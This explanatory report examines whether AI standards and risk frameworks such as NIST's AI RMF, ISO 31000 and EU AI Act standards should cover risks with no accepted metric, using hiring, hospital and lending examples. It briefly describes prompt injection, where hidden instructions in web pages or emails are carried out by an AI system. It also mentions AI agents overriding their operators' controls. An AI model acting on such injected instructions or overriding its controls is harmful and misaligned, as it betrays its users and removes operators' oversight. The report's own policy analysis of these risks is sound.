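# Should AI standards and risk management frameworks address risks that cannot be measured?

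## What counts as an unmeasured risk, and what do standards do about risk?

A technical standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a document from a recognised body that sets common requirements, methods or definitions. A risk management framework is a structured process, usually voluntary, for finding, assessing, treating and reviewing risks. Standards bodies and regulators disagree over whether these standards and frameworks should cover only measurable harms or also risks that have no accepted metric, some of which have never yet caused harm. Supporters of the narrower scope argue that nobody can check a requirement that has no measure behind it, while their opponents reply that being unable to measure a risk does not make it smaller.

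Unmeasured and speculative risks are different, though people in this dispute often use the terms interchangeably. An unmeasured risk is one for which no accepted metric or estimate exists, whether or not the harm has occurred. A metric is a defined procedure that gives a value for some property of a system or its effects. A speculative risk is one whose mechanism nobody has yet observed causing the harm in question. An AI recruitment tool may be turning away qualified women today while experts argue about how to measure the unfairness, and that risk is unmeasured but not speculative. An attack of a kind that has never happened is speculative, but testers may be able to measure some of the steps that lead up to it.

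### Two definitions of risk

*Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST does not specify how to combine the two, but the usual method is to multiply them.

Suppose a company runs a billing chatbot with a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of an error that would cost $2 million, for an expected loss of $20,000 a year. The company also faces a failure that would cost $10 billion and has never happened to anyone. If the probability of that failure is one in a million per year, the expected loss is $10,000 a year, and the company can reasonably deal with the chatbot first. If the probability is one in a hundred, the expected loss is $100 million a year, and the chatbot hardly matters. The company has no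 record to help it choose between these probabilities, so its estimate of the expected loss could vary by a factor of 10,000. If a manager leaves the probability blank, the company will probably treat it as zero in practice.

NIST lets a company rate a probability as "low" or "high" instead of giving a number, but the company still needs grounds for choosing the word. If nobody knows anything about how often an event happens, "low" is as much of a guess as "one in a million", and it is harder to prove wrong.

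A missing likelihood estimate matters most when organisations decide which risks to spend money on. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a bulletin of 22 October, introduces draft guidance on managing technology risks, including AI risks, across an enterprise. The aim is for organisations to quantify those risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other business risks and divide resources accordingly. A risk with no likelihood attached would probably rank low in that comparison, however large it really is.

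The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk differently, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", in *Risk management* (2018), a general guideline better known as ISO 31000. An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, good or bad. An ISO note, reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary page *Risk*, defines uncertainty as a complete or partial lack of information about an event, its consequence or its likelihood.

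A risk with no known likelihood still fits ISO's definition, which is about missing information. ISO also lets an organisation determine likelihood "objectively or subjectively, qualitatively or quantitatively", so an informed person's judgement is enough where no frequency exists. One of ISO's principles is that risk management should explicitly take into account the limitations and uncertainties of the information it uses.

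The definition is broad, but by itself it gives no way to rank one risk above another. The objectives are also the organisation's own, so harm to outsiders counts only if the organisation, or a law that binds it, has made avoiding that harm an objective. NIST is more explicit and names individuals, communities, society and the planet among those who may suffer harm. Both texts may change, since NIST is revising its framework and, according to ISO's project page, *Risk management*, a third edition of ISO 31000 has reached the committee draft stage.

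### Four kinds of unmeasured risk

Risks can lack a metric for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The four categories of unmeasured risk below are this report's own and do not come from any standard.

Some harms, most clearly discrimination, already occur, but people dispute how to measure them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), cites the US four-fifths rule as a precedent for quantifying discrimination. By this rule of thumb, a hiring procedure looks suspect if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and an AI tool shortlists 60 of the men and 45 of the women, the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, and the tool fails. But if exactly those 60 men and 45 women were qualified, a measure that compares error rates among qualified applicants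 would show no difference between the groups.

More data will not settle which measure of discrimination is right, because the answer depends on whether the employer may take the difference in qualifications as given. Many metrics therefore exist, but none is accepted. Schiff's *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (2026) draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and lists fairness among the concepts that have proved hard to capture in technical terms, despite repeated attempts that he calls "arguably naïve".

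Other harms could be tested for if someone wrote the test. For example, doctors who come to rely on an AI system to read scans may lose skill. A hospital could have its doctors read a set of scans unaided before the system arrives and again a year later, and count the tumours they miss each time. A standard would need agreement on which scans to use, how long to wait between tests, and how large a fall in accuracy counts as harm. NIST notes a related difficulty: systems meant to assist or replace people need some human baseline for comparison, and such baselines are hard to systematise. This is still the easiest of the four kinds to address, because researchers could develop the tests and a committee could agree on them.

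Mass-casualty misuse is a harder case. Evaluators can test whether a model gives useful help with steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, and the score serves as a proxy for a risk that cannot be measured. The score is evidence of what a determined person could do with the model, but it does not give the probability that such a person exists, gets hold of the model, succeeds at the laboratory work and escapes notice. There is also no series of past AI-assisted attacks from which to calculate a frequency. The magnitude in the NIST definition can be roughly estimated, and testing narrows the probability without producing a figure for it.

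The last kind of unmeasured risk is one that nobody has identified, so any example has to come from the past. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI system that reads the text carries them out. Researchers first described it publicly in 2022, so a careful risk assessment from 2019 could hardly have listed it. Organisations can only keep looking for today's equivalents. NIST recommends that they identify and track emergent risks and consider techniques for measuring them. ISO has also drafted guidelines for managing emerging risk, *Risk management* (2023). Even with this guidance, an organisation can start tracking a risk only after somebody has noticed it.

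### Performance and process requirements

Whether a standard can address these risks depends largely on how its clauses work. A performance requirement is a clause that states the result a system must reach in a test. For example, a clause based on the four-fifths rule might read, "The system shall shortlist applicants from every group at no less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-shortlisted group." An auditor runs the test and compares the groups' shortlisting rates.

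An organisation meets a process requirement by carrying out and recording a stated activity. ISO 31000 supplies a sample: an organisation should evaluate its existing risk management practices, evaluate any gaps and address them. Here the auditor asks for the evaluation, the list of gaps and some evidence that people acted on the list. (In ISO's usage "should" marks a recommendation. With "shall" in its place the clause would be a requirement.)

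A performance requirement needs a metric, usually a very exact one. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of the US federal standard for children's booster seats, which is more than 18,000 words long and specifies the temperature (71 to 82 °C) for washing the crash dummies' clothes before a test. Nobody can write such a requirement for a risk that has no metric, so a standard could address unmeasured risks mainly through process clauses.

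The two types also fail differently. Schiff, who calls performance requirements "outcome-based", finds that they let organisations choose how to comply but can be hard to audit and open to gaming. Process requirements are often easier to verify, but badly designed ones become box-ticking exercises. An organisation can hold every meeting and file every form that a process clause requires without making its product any safer.

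Existing AI standards are not all clearly either process standards or performance standards. Schiff treats the NIST framework as a process standard. He cites two joint technical reports from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), one on testing robustness and one on assessing bias, that include expectations about performance but often stop short of numerical thresholds. The Ada Lovelace Institute described a European project on the "trustworthiness characteristics" of AI that was to contain only "example metrics". Committees have been cautious about setting thresholds even where they have something to measure. Limiting AI standards to requirements that a test result can decide would mean removing much of their current content, including clauses about measurable harms.

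### Who writes the documents

NIST, founded in 1901, is responsible for measurement standards in the United States, from the official time to data encryption (The National, *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name*, 2026). It is part of the Department of Commerce, and its AI centre has had three names. The Biden administration founded the centre as the AI Safety Institute (FedScoop, *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name matches the administration's vocabulary, since President Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the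 term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The centre uses "super intelligence" to include ordinary commercial AI systems, without implying that they have superhuman ability.

The centre tests models and helps industry develop voluntary standards. Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. NIST says on the web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* that the centre's national security evaluations will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

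Judging by the examples, "demonstrable" does not quite mean "measurable". For chemical weapons, testers can demonstrate that a model has a dangerous capability, but not how likely an attack is. The centre's scope therefore already includes some risks whose likelihood nobody has measured, provided that a capability test can substitute for that measurement.

ISO, a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, has developed AI standards since 2017 with the IEC, which covers electrical and electronic technology. Their European counterparts, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC), are developing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Some of these are meant to give companies that follow them a presumption of conformity with the Act.

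### Why a voluntary standard matters

No company breaks the law merely by ignoring ISO 31000 or the NIST framework. But the scope of such documents matters outside the committees that write them, because buyers, courts and legislators all borrow from them.

Contracts are the most direct way for a voluntary standard to become compulsory. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a commentary from August 2026, gives the example of SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Contractors must implement it under federal procurement rules and under FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use. NIST's guidance on supply-chain security has also become compulsory in particular procurements. The commentary says the same could happen to NIST's new draft on the security of AI data centres, although NIST presents the draft as voluntary for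 the private sector. Suppliers who want government business have little choice but to comply, and a purchasing department that writes a standard into its contracts also adopts the standard's omissions.

Legislators and agencies also refer to standards. The US workplace safety regulator often cites standards from the American National Standards Institute, a private body, and updates its rules as new versions appear. The booster-seat standard is itself binding federal law. Schiff calls a voluntary technical standard "de facto mandatory" when a law refers to it.

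In court, a standard can serve as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. The Ada Lovelace Institute observes that compliance may therefore protect a company from liability, which gives companies an interest in what the standard leaves out. If a standard has no clause on a risk, a company that ignored the risk can still show that it followed its industry's recognised practice.

That defence will not always succeed. The Institute draws a comparison with medical malpractice trials, where expert witnesses help to establish what reasonable care would have been, and compliance with a standard does not necessarily clear the doctor. Judges could likewise hold AI companies to more than the written standard. But a court usually hears a case after somebody has been hurt, so litigation is a poor way to correct a standard on mass-casualty weapons, though it is tolerable for one on hiring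 software.

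## How does NIST guidance treat risks it cannot measure?

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The part that organisations apply, *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions: govern (set up policies and responsibilities), map (understand the context and identify risks), measure (assess those risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). Each function contains numbered outcomes, such as MEASURE 1.1, and a companion Playbook contains suggested steps towards each one. Organisations may choose among the outcomes, which NIST does not intend as a checklist. A company can therefore skip every outcome that deals with unmeasured risk and still truthfully say that it uses the framework.

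### What NIST says about the limits of measurement

In the framework's discussion of risk, NIST writes that being unable to measure an AI risk does not imply that a system "necessarily poses either a high or low risk". The lack of a metric is therefore not evidence that a product is safe or that it is dangerous. This reasoning is sound, but a developer deciding whether to release a product has to make some assumption about the risk, and the reasoning leaves open what that should be.

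NIST also lists seven difficulties with measuring AI risk, two of which (emergent risks and the lack of human baselines) came up in the previous section. The other five are as follows:

- A company that buys a model or data from a supplier may use different risk metrics from the supplier's, and the supplier may not disclose its own.
- Experts have not agreed on robust and verifiable methods of measurement. The methods that exist can be too simple, open to gaming, or blind to differences between the groups affected.
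- A measurement early in a system's life may differ from a later one, because some risks are latent at first and grow as the system adapts.
- Results from a laboratory may not match what happens in real use.
- Some systems are so opaque, or so badly documented, that nobody can tell what a measurement of them means.

Several of these problems would remain even if every risk had a metric. An auditor can check a laboratory score, but according to NIST, that score may differ from the risk people face once the system is in use. So a rule that limited standards to measurable risks would also have to specify how good the measurements must be.

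### One risk, from identification to tracking

Suppose the hospital from the previous section, whose doctors may lose skill once an AI system reads their scans, follows the framework before introducing the system. The first difficulty arises under MAP 5.1, where NIST asks organisations to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they have identified. They can draw on expected use, experience with similar systems, public incident reports, outside feedback or other data. The hospital has some basis for estimating magnitude, since it knows how many scans its doctors would have to read alone if the system failed, but it has almost no basis for estimating likelihood, and MAP 5.1 makes no exception for such cases.

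Under MEASURE 1.1, organisations select metrics "starting with the most significant AI risks" and document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. They have to decide which risks are most significant before they have measured any of them, so NIST evidently expects people to form a rough judgement of importance without a metric.

NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook's chapter on this function, asks organisations to justify each decision not to measure and to record the metrics they considered but did not use. The hospital might write that it rejected a yearly test of unaided reading because the test would take each doctor away from patients for a day. Readers would then know that the hospital could measure the risk but had chosen not to, and a regulator or a patients' group could argue about whether a day was too long. This is probably the most useful result of documentation, since a risk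 register without reasons doesn't show whether an organisation was unable to measure a risk or decided against it.

The MEASURE 3.2 outcome covers settings where current techniques cannot easily assess a risk or where no metric is available yet. NIST asks only that organisations have "considered" approaches to tracking the risk, so an organisation that thought about tracking and decided against it would seem to comply. MEASURE 3.1 is firmer, asking that approaches, staff and documentation be "in place" to regularly identify and track existing, unanticipated and emergent risks.

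The Playbook's suggestions for MEASURE 3.2 are more concrete. NIST proposes ways for people to seek redress when a system's output is faulty, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report faults), research on how users behave, and consultation with the people affected. It also suggests that the organisation name those responsible for tracking emergent risks. In the hospital, a senior radiologist might interview colleagues every six months and learn that many of them now open the AI's reading before they look at the scan. That would be a good reason to start measuring loss of skill, although the interviews would not measure it themselves.

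In the Playbook, NIST asks organisations to determine and document "the rate of occurrence and severity level" of complex or difficult-to-measure risks when they allocate resources or decide whether to go ahead with the next version of a system. This is hard to follow, because a risk would not be especially difficult to measure if its rate of occurrence were known. The sensible reading is that tracking produces rough counts, such as three complaints for every thousand scans, and that these are better than nothing.

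Rough counts work for harms that already happen and that somebody notices. They work badly when a skill such as finding tumours fades over several years, because patients cannot complain about a tumour that nobody has found. They fail altogether for speculative risks. Before the first AI-assisted biological attack, the rate of occurrence is zero, and an organisation that followed the instruction literally would use that zero in its go/no-go decision.

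### What happens to a risk with no level?

Recording and tracking a risk takes few resources. Decisions that require more come under the manage function, which NIST describes as allocating resources to "mapped and measured risks". Under MANAGE 1.2, organisations rank risks for treatment by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST advises them to set priorities by "assessed risk level and potential impact".

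Suppose the hospital scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiplies the two scores. Many organisations do something like this, though NIST does not require it. A breakdown of the AI system scores 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, which gives 12. Reports filed under the wrong patient's name score 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact, which gives 8. Loss of skill has an impact of 4 but an unknown likelihood, so its score could be anywhere from 4 to 20, and it could be either the most or the least urgent of the three.

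NIST's statement about high and low risk means that the hospital may not infer that a risk is high or low from the lack of a measurement. But a ranking has to give every risk a position. The hospital could rate the loss of skill at the top of the range, which would put it first. It could rank by potential impact alone, which would put the loss of skill level with a breakdown. It could also leave the row blank and spend its budget on the other two risks, which would still satisfy MEASURE 1.1 if it had written down why it did not measure the loss of skill. A busy organisation will probably leave the row blank, because that avoids an argument.

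A stated risk tolerance could settle the matter. The hospital might decide, for example, not to deploy a system with a severe potential impact until it has at least a rough estimate of the likelihood. NIST does not prescribe any tolerance, and says organisations should define a "reasonable" one themselves where no law or sector guideline does. It admits that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts as long as the challenges of specifying tolerances remain unresolved.

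NIST has good reasons not to set a limit on acceptable risk. An error rate that is harmless in a music recommender could kill people in a system that calculates drug doses, so a single limit for all AI would make little sense. How much danger the public should bear is also a political question, and NIST is a measurement agency with no mandate to answer it. But this lets the organisation that profits from a system decide how much unmeasured risk is acceptable, including risk to people outside the organisation.

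MEASURE 2.6 is one of two parts of the framework that could stop a system whose risks nobody has measured. It places the burden of proof on the organisation, which demonstrates that the system it will deploy is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed its tolerance. On a strict reading, an organisation that cannot estimate a severe risk has not met this outcome, because it cannot show that the risk is within tolerance. In practice, the organisation sets the tolerance and judges its own demonstration, so the strict reading applies only if the organisation chooses it.

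If a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", NIST also advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely until they can manage the risks sufficiently. It gives three examples: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are actually occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present". An organisation can recognise harms that are occurring by looking for them. The third example is harder to apply, because NIST does not say how probable a catastrophe must be before the risk is "present".

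If any possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a pause, following the advice would halt a great deal of AI development, and few developers would accept it. If the catastrophe has to be likely, the organisation needs the estimate of likelihood that it lacks. An organisation could choose a rule in between, such as stopping when tests show that a system has a particular dangerous capability, but it would have to write that rule itself. The advice is still notable because it appears in a voluntary document from a measurement agency and does not make a pause conditional on a metric.

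The manage function also has two outcomes that don't require estimating a risk. Organisations follow procedures to respond to a previously unknown risk once they identify it (MANAGE 2.3), and they keep mechanisms, with named people responsible, for switching off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use (MANAGE 2.4). For example, a hospital can rehearse a week without its AI system even if it doesn't know how likely it is to have to work without it. These preparations suit risks that nobody has identified yet, but they help mostly after something has gone wrong.

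### Does the Generative AI Profile contradict itself?

In July 2024 NIST added a supplement for systems that generate text, images and other content. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They range from "confabulation", meaning false statements that a system presents confidently, to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The profile then lists many suggested actions.

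Two passages in the profile seem to conflict. Near the start, NIST limits the document to "risks for which there is an existing empirical evidence base". It excludes, for example, "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems" (GAI means generative AI). Yet in action MS-1.1-009, NIST asks organisations to track and document "all GAI risks that cannot be measured quantitatively" and to explain why they cannot measure them, such as because of technological limits or a shortage of resources.

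The two passages are compatible because a risk can be supported by evidence even if it cannot be quantified. NIST excludes risks that lack evidence, which this report calls speculative, while the action covers risks that cannot be quantified, which this report calls unmeasured. One of NIST's own examples is the long-term effect of disinformation on trust in public institutions. There is enough evidence of disinformation for that risk to fall within the profile, but nobody can state how much trust a given model will destroy, so a company would record the risk under MS-1.1-009.

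The context suggests that "all" covers only the twelve risks and not speculative ones, since NIST defines the twelve first and presents the actions as ways to manage them. Although NIST declined to describe speculative risks in the profile, it did not tell anyone to ignore them. It says that the original framework and its Playbook already apply to generative AI, so an organisation that uses both documents still has MEASURE 3.1, which refers to unanticipated and emergent risks.

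The entry on weapons fits the distinction less neatly. It begins "In the future", and NIST concedes that some of the capabilities it describes are beyond existing tools. The entry cites research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. Those studies predate the profile, and their results do not apply to later models. NIST included AI-assisted attacks with such weapons even though they were still a speculative risk in 2024.

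NIST probably uses "empirical evidence base" to mean that researchers have investigated a risk, whether or not they found any harm. That test seems reasonable, and it excludes fewer risks than the word "speculative" suggests. But it depends on which risks researchers have chosen to study, and NIST does not say how much research is enough. The profile leaves out risks that nobody has studied, so a company that relies on it to decide what to study will not find them there.

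NIST planned to deal with this by adding risks in later updates as evidence of them appeared, but this approach delays guidance. None of the twelve categories is about AI agents that override their operators' controls, a risk that many people would have called speculative in 2024. By October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies had issued voluntary practices for such incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

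### How the profile's actions deal with unmeasured risks

Like the framework, the profile leaves a gap between recording a risk and acting on it. In action MS-1.1-009, NIST also tells organisations to include unmeasured risks in "marginal risks", a term that usually means the danger a system adds to what would exist without it. A company that compares its model with a search engine should therefore count both measured and unmeasured dangers. The action contains no method for doing so, and the total marginal risk remains unknown if part of it is unmeasured.

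Decisions about release depend much more on numbers. In GV-1.3-002, NIST suggests minimum thresholds for approving deployment that reflect "measurement of GAI capabilities and risks". Under MG-1.3-001, an organisation mitigates, transfers or avoids the risks that exceed its tolerance, and documents its trade-offs for those that do not. If a risk has no estimate, the organisation must judge which group it belongs in, and documenting trade-offs takes less work than mitigating, transferring or avoiding the risk.

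Each action also carries labels for the risks it addresses, but these are narrower than the action's text. NIST labels MS-1.1-009 only "Information Integrity", although the action refers to all risks that cannot be measured. The matching action under MEASURE 3.2, on processes for identifying emergent risks, is labeled for confabulation and for how people interact with AI systems. A company that filtered the profile for weapons risks would find neither action. The narrow labels may be an accident of how NIST produced the document, since the public working group behind it concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment, and the disclosure of incidents.

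Other actions do cover weapons risks in depth, and several of them need no estimate of likelihood. NIST suggests that developers bring in national security professionals, work through how an attacker might use the system, evaluate new methods of measuring the risk, and write a test plan and a response policy before they build highly capable models. Under GV-1.3-007, they should have a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. The companion action, GV-1.3-006, repeats the framework's examples of unacceptable risk but changes the last one from catastrophic risks that "are present" to "large-scale risks" that "could occur".

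"Could occur" is easier to satisfy than "are present" and better suits a risk with no known likelihood, but the action is milder. Organisations re-examine their tolerances to account for such risks and others, including the "unknown long-term performance characteristics" of generative AI. NIST therefore says an unknown should influence how much risk a company accepts, but the company still chooses the new tolerance.

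NIST's guidance on whistleblowers is narrower. GV-2.1-005 suggests protecting employees who report, on reasonable belief, that their organisation is breaking the law, has already caused harm, or poses a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety. The evidence requirement guards against damaging reports based on a hunch. But an AI company's employees are often best placed to notice a new danger, and may do so months before anyone has substantiated it. An engineer who once saw an unreleased model do something alarming, but could not reproduce it, would have no clear protection under this wording. Protecting good-faith reports inside the company would do more to help organisations find emergent risks early than protecting reports only once the evidence is strong.

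In the same profile, NIST advises organisations that are planning measurements to consider the danger of relying too heavily on quantitative metrics without understanding their limits. It also asks them to show that each metric measures the concept it is meant to measure, and to avoid drawing conclusions about a system from narrow or anecdotal tests. A company that took this advice seriously would probably reclassify some of its measured risks as unmeasured.

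### The revision and the AI Action Plan

NIST is now rewriting the framework. Its main web page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, carried a notice of the revision in June 2026, and in late August its online resource centre still described the new version as in progress. Neither notice gave a date or offered a draft for comment. NIST will update the Playbook only after it finishes the framework. The 2023 text remains in force for now, and it is unclear whether the new version will keep the statement about high and low risk or the advice to stop when catastrophic risks are present.

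Meanwhile, NIST released a concept note in April 2026 for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published in August, describes how to design evaluations of AI systems for different applications (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). NIST invited comments on the draft until 6 October. Better evaluation methods could make some unmeasured risks measurable, and the hospital's problem is a good candidate. But an organisation would still need a way to rank the risks that remain unmeasured.

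One part of the revision is already public. In a note on the web version of its *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST says that the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 instructed it to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction selects references by subject, regardless of whether good metrics exist for the harms involved.

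The environmental material best shows that a framework's scope depends on what the government of the day wants in it as well as on what can be measured. Under MEASURE 2.12, organisations assess and document the environmental impact of training and running AI models, and in the profile NIST suggests that they measure or estimate energy and water consumption. A data centre's electricity use is among the easiest things in either document to measure. MEASURE 2.12 does not contain the words "climate change", so NIST will have to decide whether the instruction about climate change applies to it. If it does, the revised framework will lose a measurable impact and may keep several unmeasured ones. A rule limiting the framework to measurable harms would not have protected the environmental clause.

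The instruction on diversity could also affect how organisations find risks. GOVERN 3 deals with workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and under GOVERN 3.1 a team that is diverse in its demographics, disciplines, experience and expertise informs decisions about risk. NIST's reason is that a diverse team shares its ideas and assumptions more openly, which creates opportunities to identify "existing and emergent risks". NIST could keep the part about disciplines and expertise and drop the rest. If it deletes the whole outcome, organisations will lose one of the framework's few suggestions for finding risks that nobody has yet noticed.

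## How do ISO and European standards treat harms that resist measurement?

Like NIST, the international standards from ISO and the IEC let each organisation decide how much unmeasured risk it will accept. European AI standards differ mainly in whose harm counts, because they support a law that protects people outside the company. But the EU has not settled how a company should measure harm to people's rights, and people disagree about whether a standards committee should decide this.

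### What can an auditor check in a qualitative assessment?

In 2023 ISO and the IEC published two AI documents that companies can use alongside ISO 31000. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts that general guideline to AI. Like ISO 31000, it is guidance, so auditors do not certify companies against it. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, assessments and reviews through which a company controls its AI work. An outside body can certify a company that meets these requirements. Roberts and Ziosi found in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that companies have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, unlike most international AI standards.

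None of the three documents requires a company to state likelihood as a number. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the usual tool, a grid of severity against likelihood. The grid is much like the hospital's scores but often uses words instead of numbers. In the paper's sample scales, severity runs from "negligible" (no injury, or temporary discomfort) to "significant" (serious injury, permanent impairment or death), and likelihood runs from "unlikely" to "very likely". The company sets out in its own policy which combinations of severity and likelihood it will tolerate.

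A bank that uses AI to score loan applications might fear that the system wrongly turns away people from one ethnic group. The bank does not know how often this happens, so its staff rate the likelihood as "possible". Severity is harder to rate, because a wrongful refusal injures nobody and the sample scale would count it as negligible even if the applicant loses a house as a result. The bank has to invent its own scale for lost opportunities and set its own limit on what is acceptable. Pouget and Zuhdi found no meaningful guidance on how to do this in ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 or the NIST framework.

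An auditor can ask the bank for its rating scale, the names and qualifications of the people who chose "possible", the evidence they considered, the safeguards that followed and the date of the next review. The auditor can also look for contradictions. If the bank had rated the risk "unlikely" while its complaints department received a letter about discrimination every month, the bank would need to correct the rating. But the auditor cannot establish that "possible" is the right rating. Two banks with identical software could choose different ratings, treat the risk differently and both pass the audit.

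### From the organisation's objectives to people's rights

Because ISO 31000 defines risk by its effect on the organisation's objectives, a bank could record discrimination against applicants purely as a risk of lawsuits and bad press. The same discrimination would then be a smaller risk in a country with weak discrimination law. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a company to assess the potential consequences of its AI systems for individuals and society, but the company still decides how much of that harm it will accept.

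The EU's AI Act focuses on the people who may be harmed. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. The EU's charter of fundamental rights lists fifty rights, including privacy and non-discrimination.

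Article 9 covers risks that are "known" or "reasonably foreseeable", and neither term depends on a metric. Discrimination in lending is a known risk, even though experts dispute how to measure it. A speculative risk can also be covered if a competent provider could reasonably have foreseen it, although the article does not state how much evidence makes a risk foreseeable. A risk that nobody could have anticipated is not covered until it shows up, for example in the data that providers must collect after a system goes on sale.

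The article is stricter about testing. Providers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A provider has to look for risks whether or not it can measure them, but it must define measures before testing. Lawmakers did not specify these measures, so the requirement's effect depends heavily on the standards that supply the details.

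CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also known as prEN 18228, is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC intends it for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and explicitly not for "managing risk faced by organizations". Like NIST, it defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so it has the same problem when the likelihood of a harm is unknown.

The CEN-CENELEC draft allows some evidence other than measurements. It defines "objective evidence" as data that support the existence or truth of something, which a provider can obtain by observation, measurement, test "or by other means". Records of interviews with refused applicants seem to qualify. Providers must also set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify acceptable levels. An annex discusses how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights.

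A bank that followed this draft could set its own limit on unequal treatment, test its system against that limit and keep the results. This improves on the terms "possible" and "unlikely", because an auditor could find that the system had failed the bank's own test. But a bank could still make the audit easy by setting a lenient limit, unless the auditor had grounds to challenge the reasons behind it.

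### How a European standard acquires legal force

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to follow them. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, and later publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a high-risk system that follows the standard complies with the legal requirements the standard covers, which can include any of those in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. Galvagna (2023) explains in *Inclusive AI governance* that this presumption makes a provider harder to punish but does not shield it completely from liability.

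If the risk management standard consists mostly of process requirements, the presumption of conformity will also rest mostly on process. A provider that carried out every step but underestimated a risk in good faith would probably still benefit from the presumption. The quality of the steps would therefore matter a great deal for harms with no accepted metric, because the authority would have no agreed result to check the provider's paperwork against.

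According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. To speed up the work, they decided that a draft could skip its formal vote if the preceding enquiry, in which national members and others comment, had a positive outcome. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee will then deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. If the draft on risk management skips the vote, objections to its treatment of fundamental rights will not affect the version that companies use first.

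The Finnish national enquiry on that draft closed on 9 July 2026, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the German one as running until 11 November.

One standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has reached the Official Journal. It became a harmonised standard in October 2026, and the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. No harmonised standard yet exists for the duty to identify and reduce risks under Article 9. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, which are subject to separate duties.

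Lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules partly because the standards were not ready. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and came into force later that month. The rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, the original date given in Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026). People who apply for jobs or loans will therefore wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028.

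### Ten loans in each group

Discrimination shows why the detail is hard to write even where metrics exist. Suppose ten people from group A and ten from group B apply to the bank for the same loan. Eight from group A would repay it, and five from group B would. Suppose also that the bank's AI system predicts repayment perfectly and the bank lends to exactly the people who would repay.

The bank approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B, a ratio of 0.63, so the system fails the four-fifths rule. The measure usually called equal opportunity compares only qualified applicants, who here are the people who would repay. The system approves all eight of them in group A and all five in group B, so it passes.

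The bank could satisfy the four-fifths rule by refusing two of the good borrowers in group A. It would then approve six people from group A and five from group B, a ratio of 0.83. But the bank would lend to only 75% of the good borrowers in group A, compared with 100% in group B, so the system would fail on equal opportunity, which it met under the original policy.

| Lending policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio of approval rates (B to A) | Good borrowers approved in A | Good borrowers approved in B | Loans that default |
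|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
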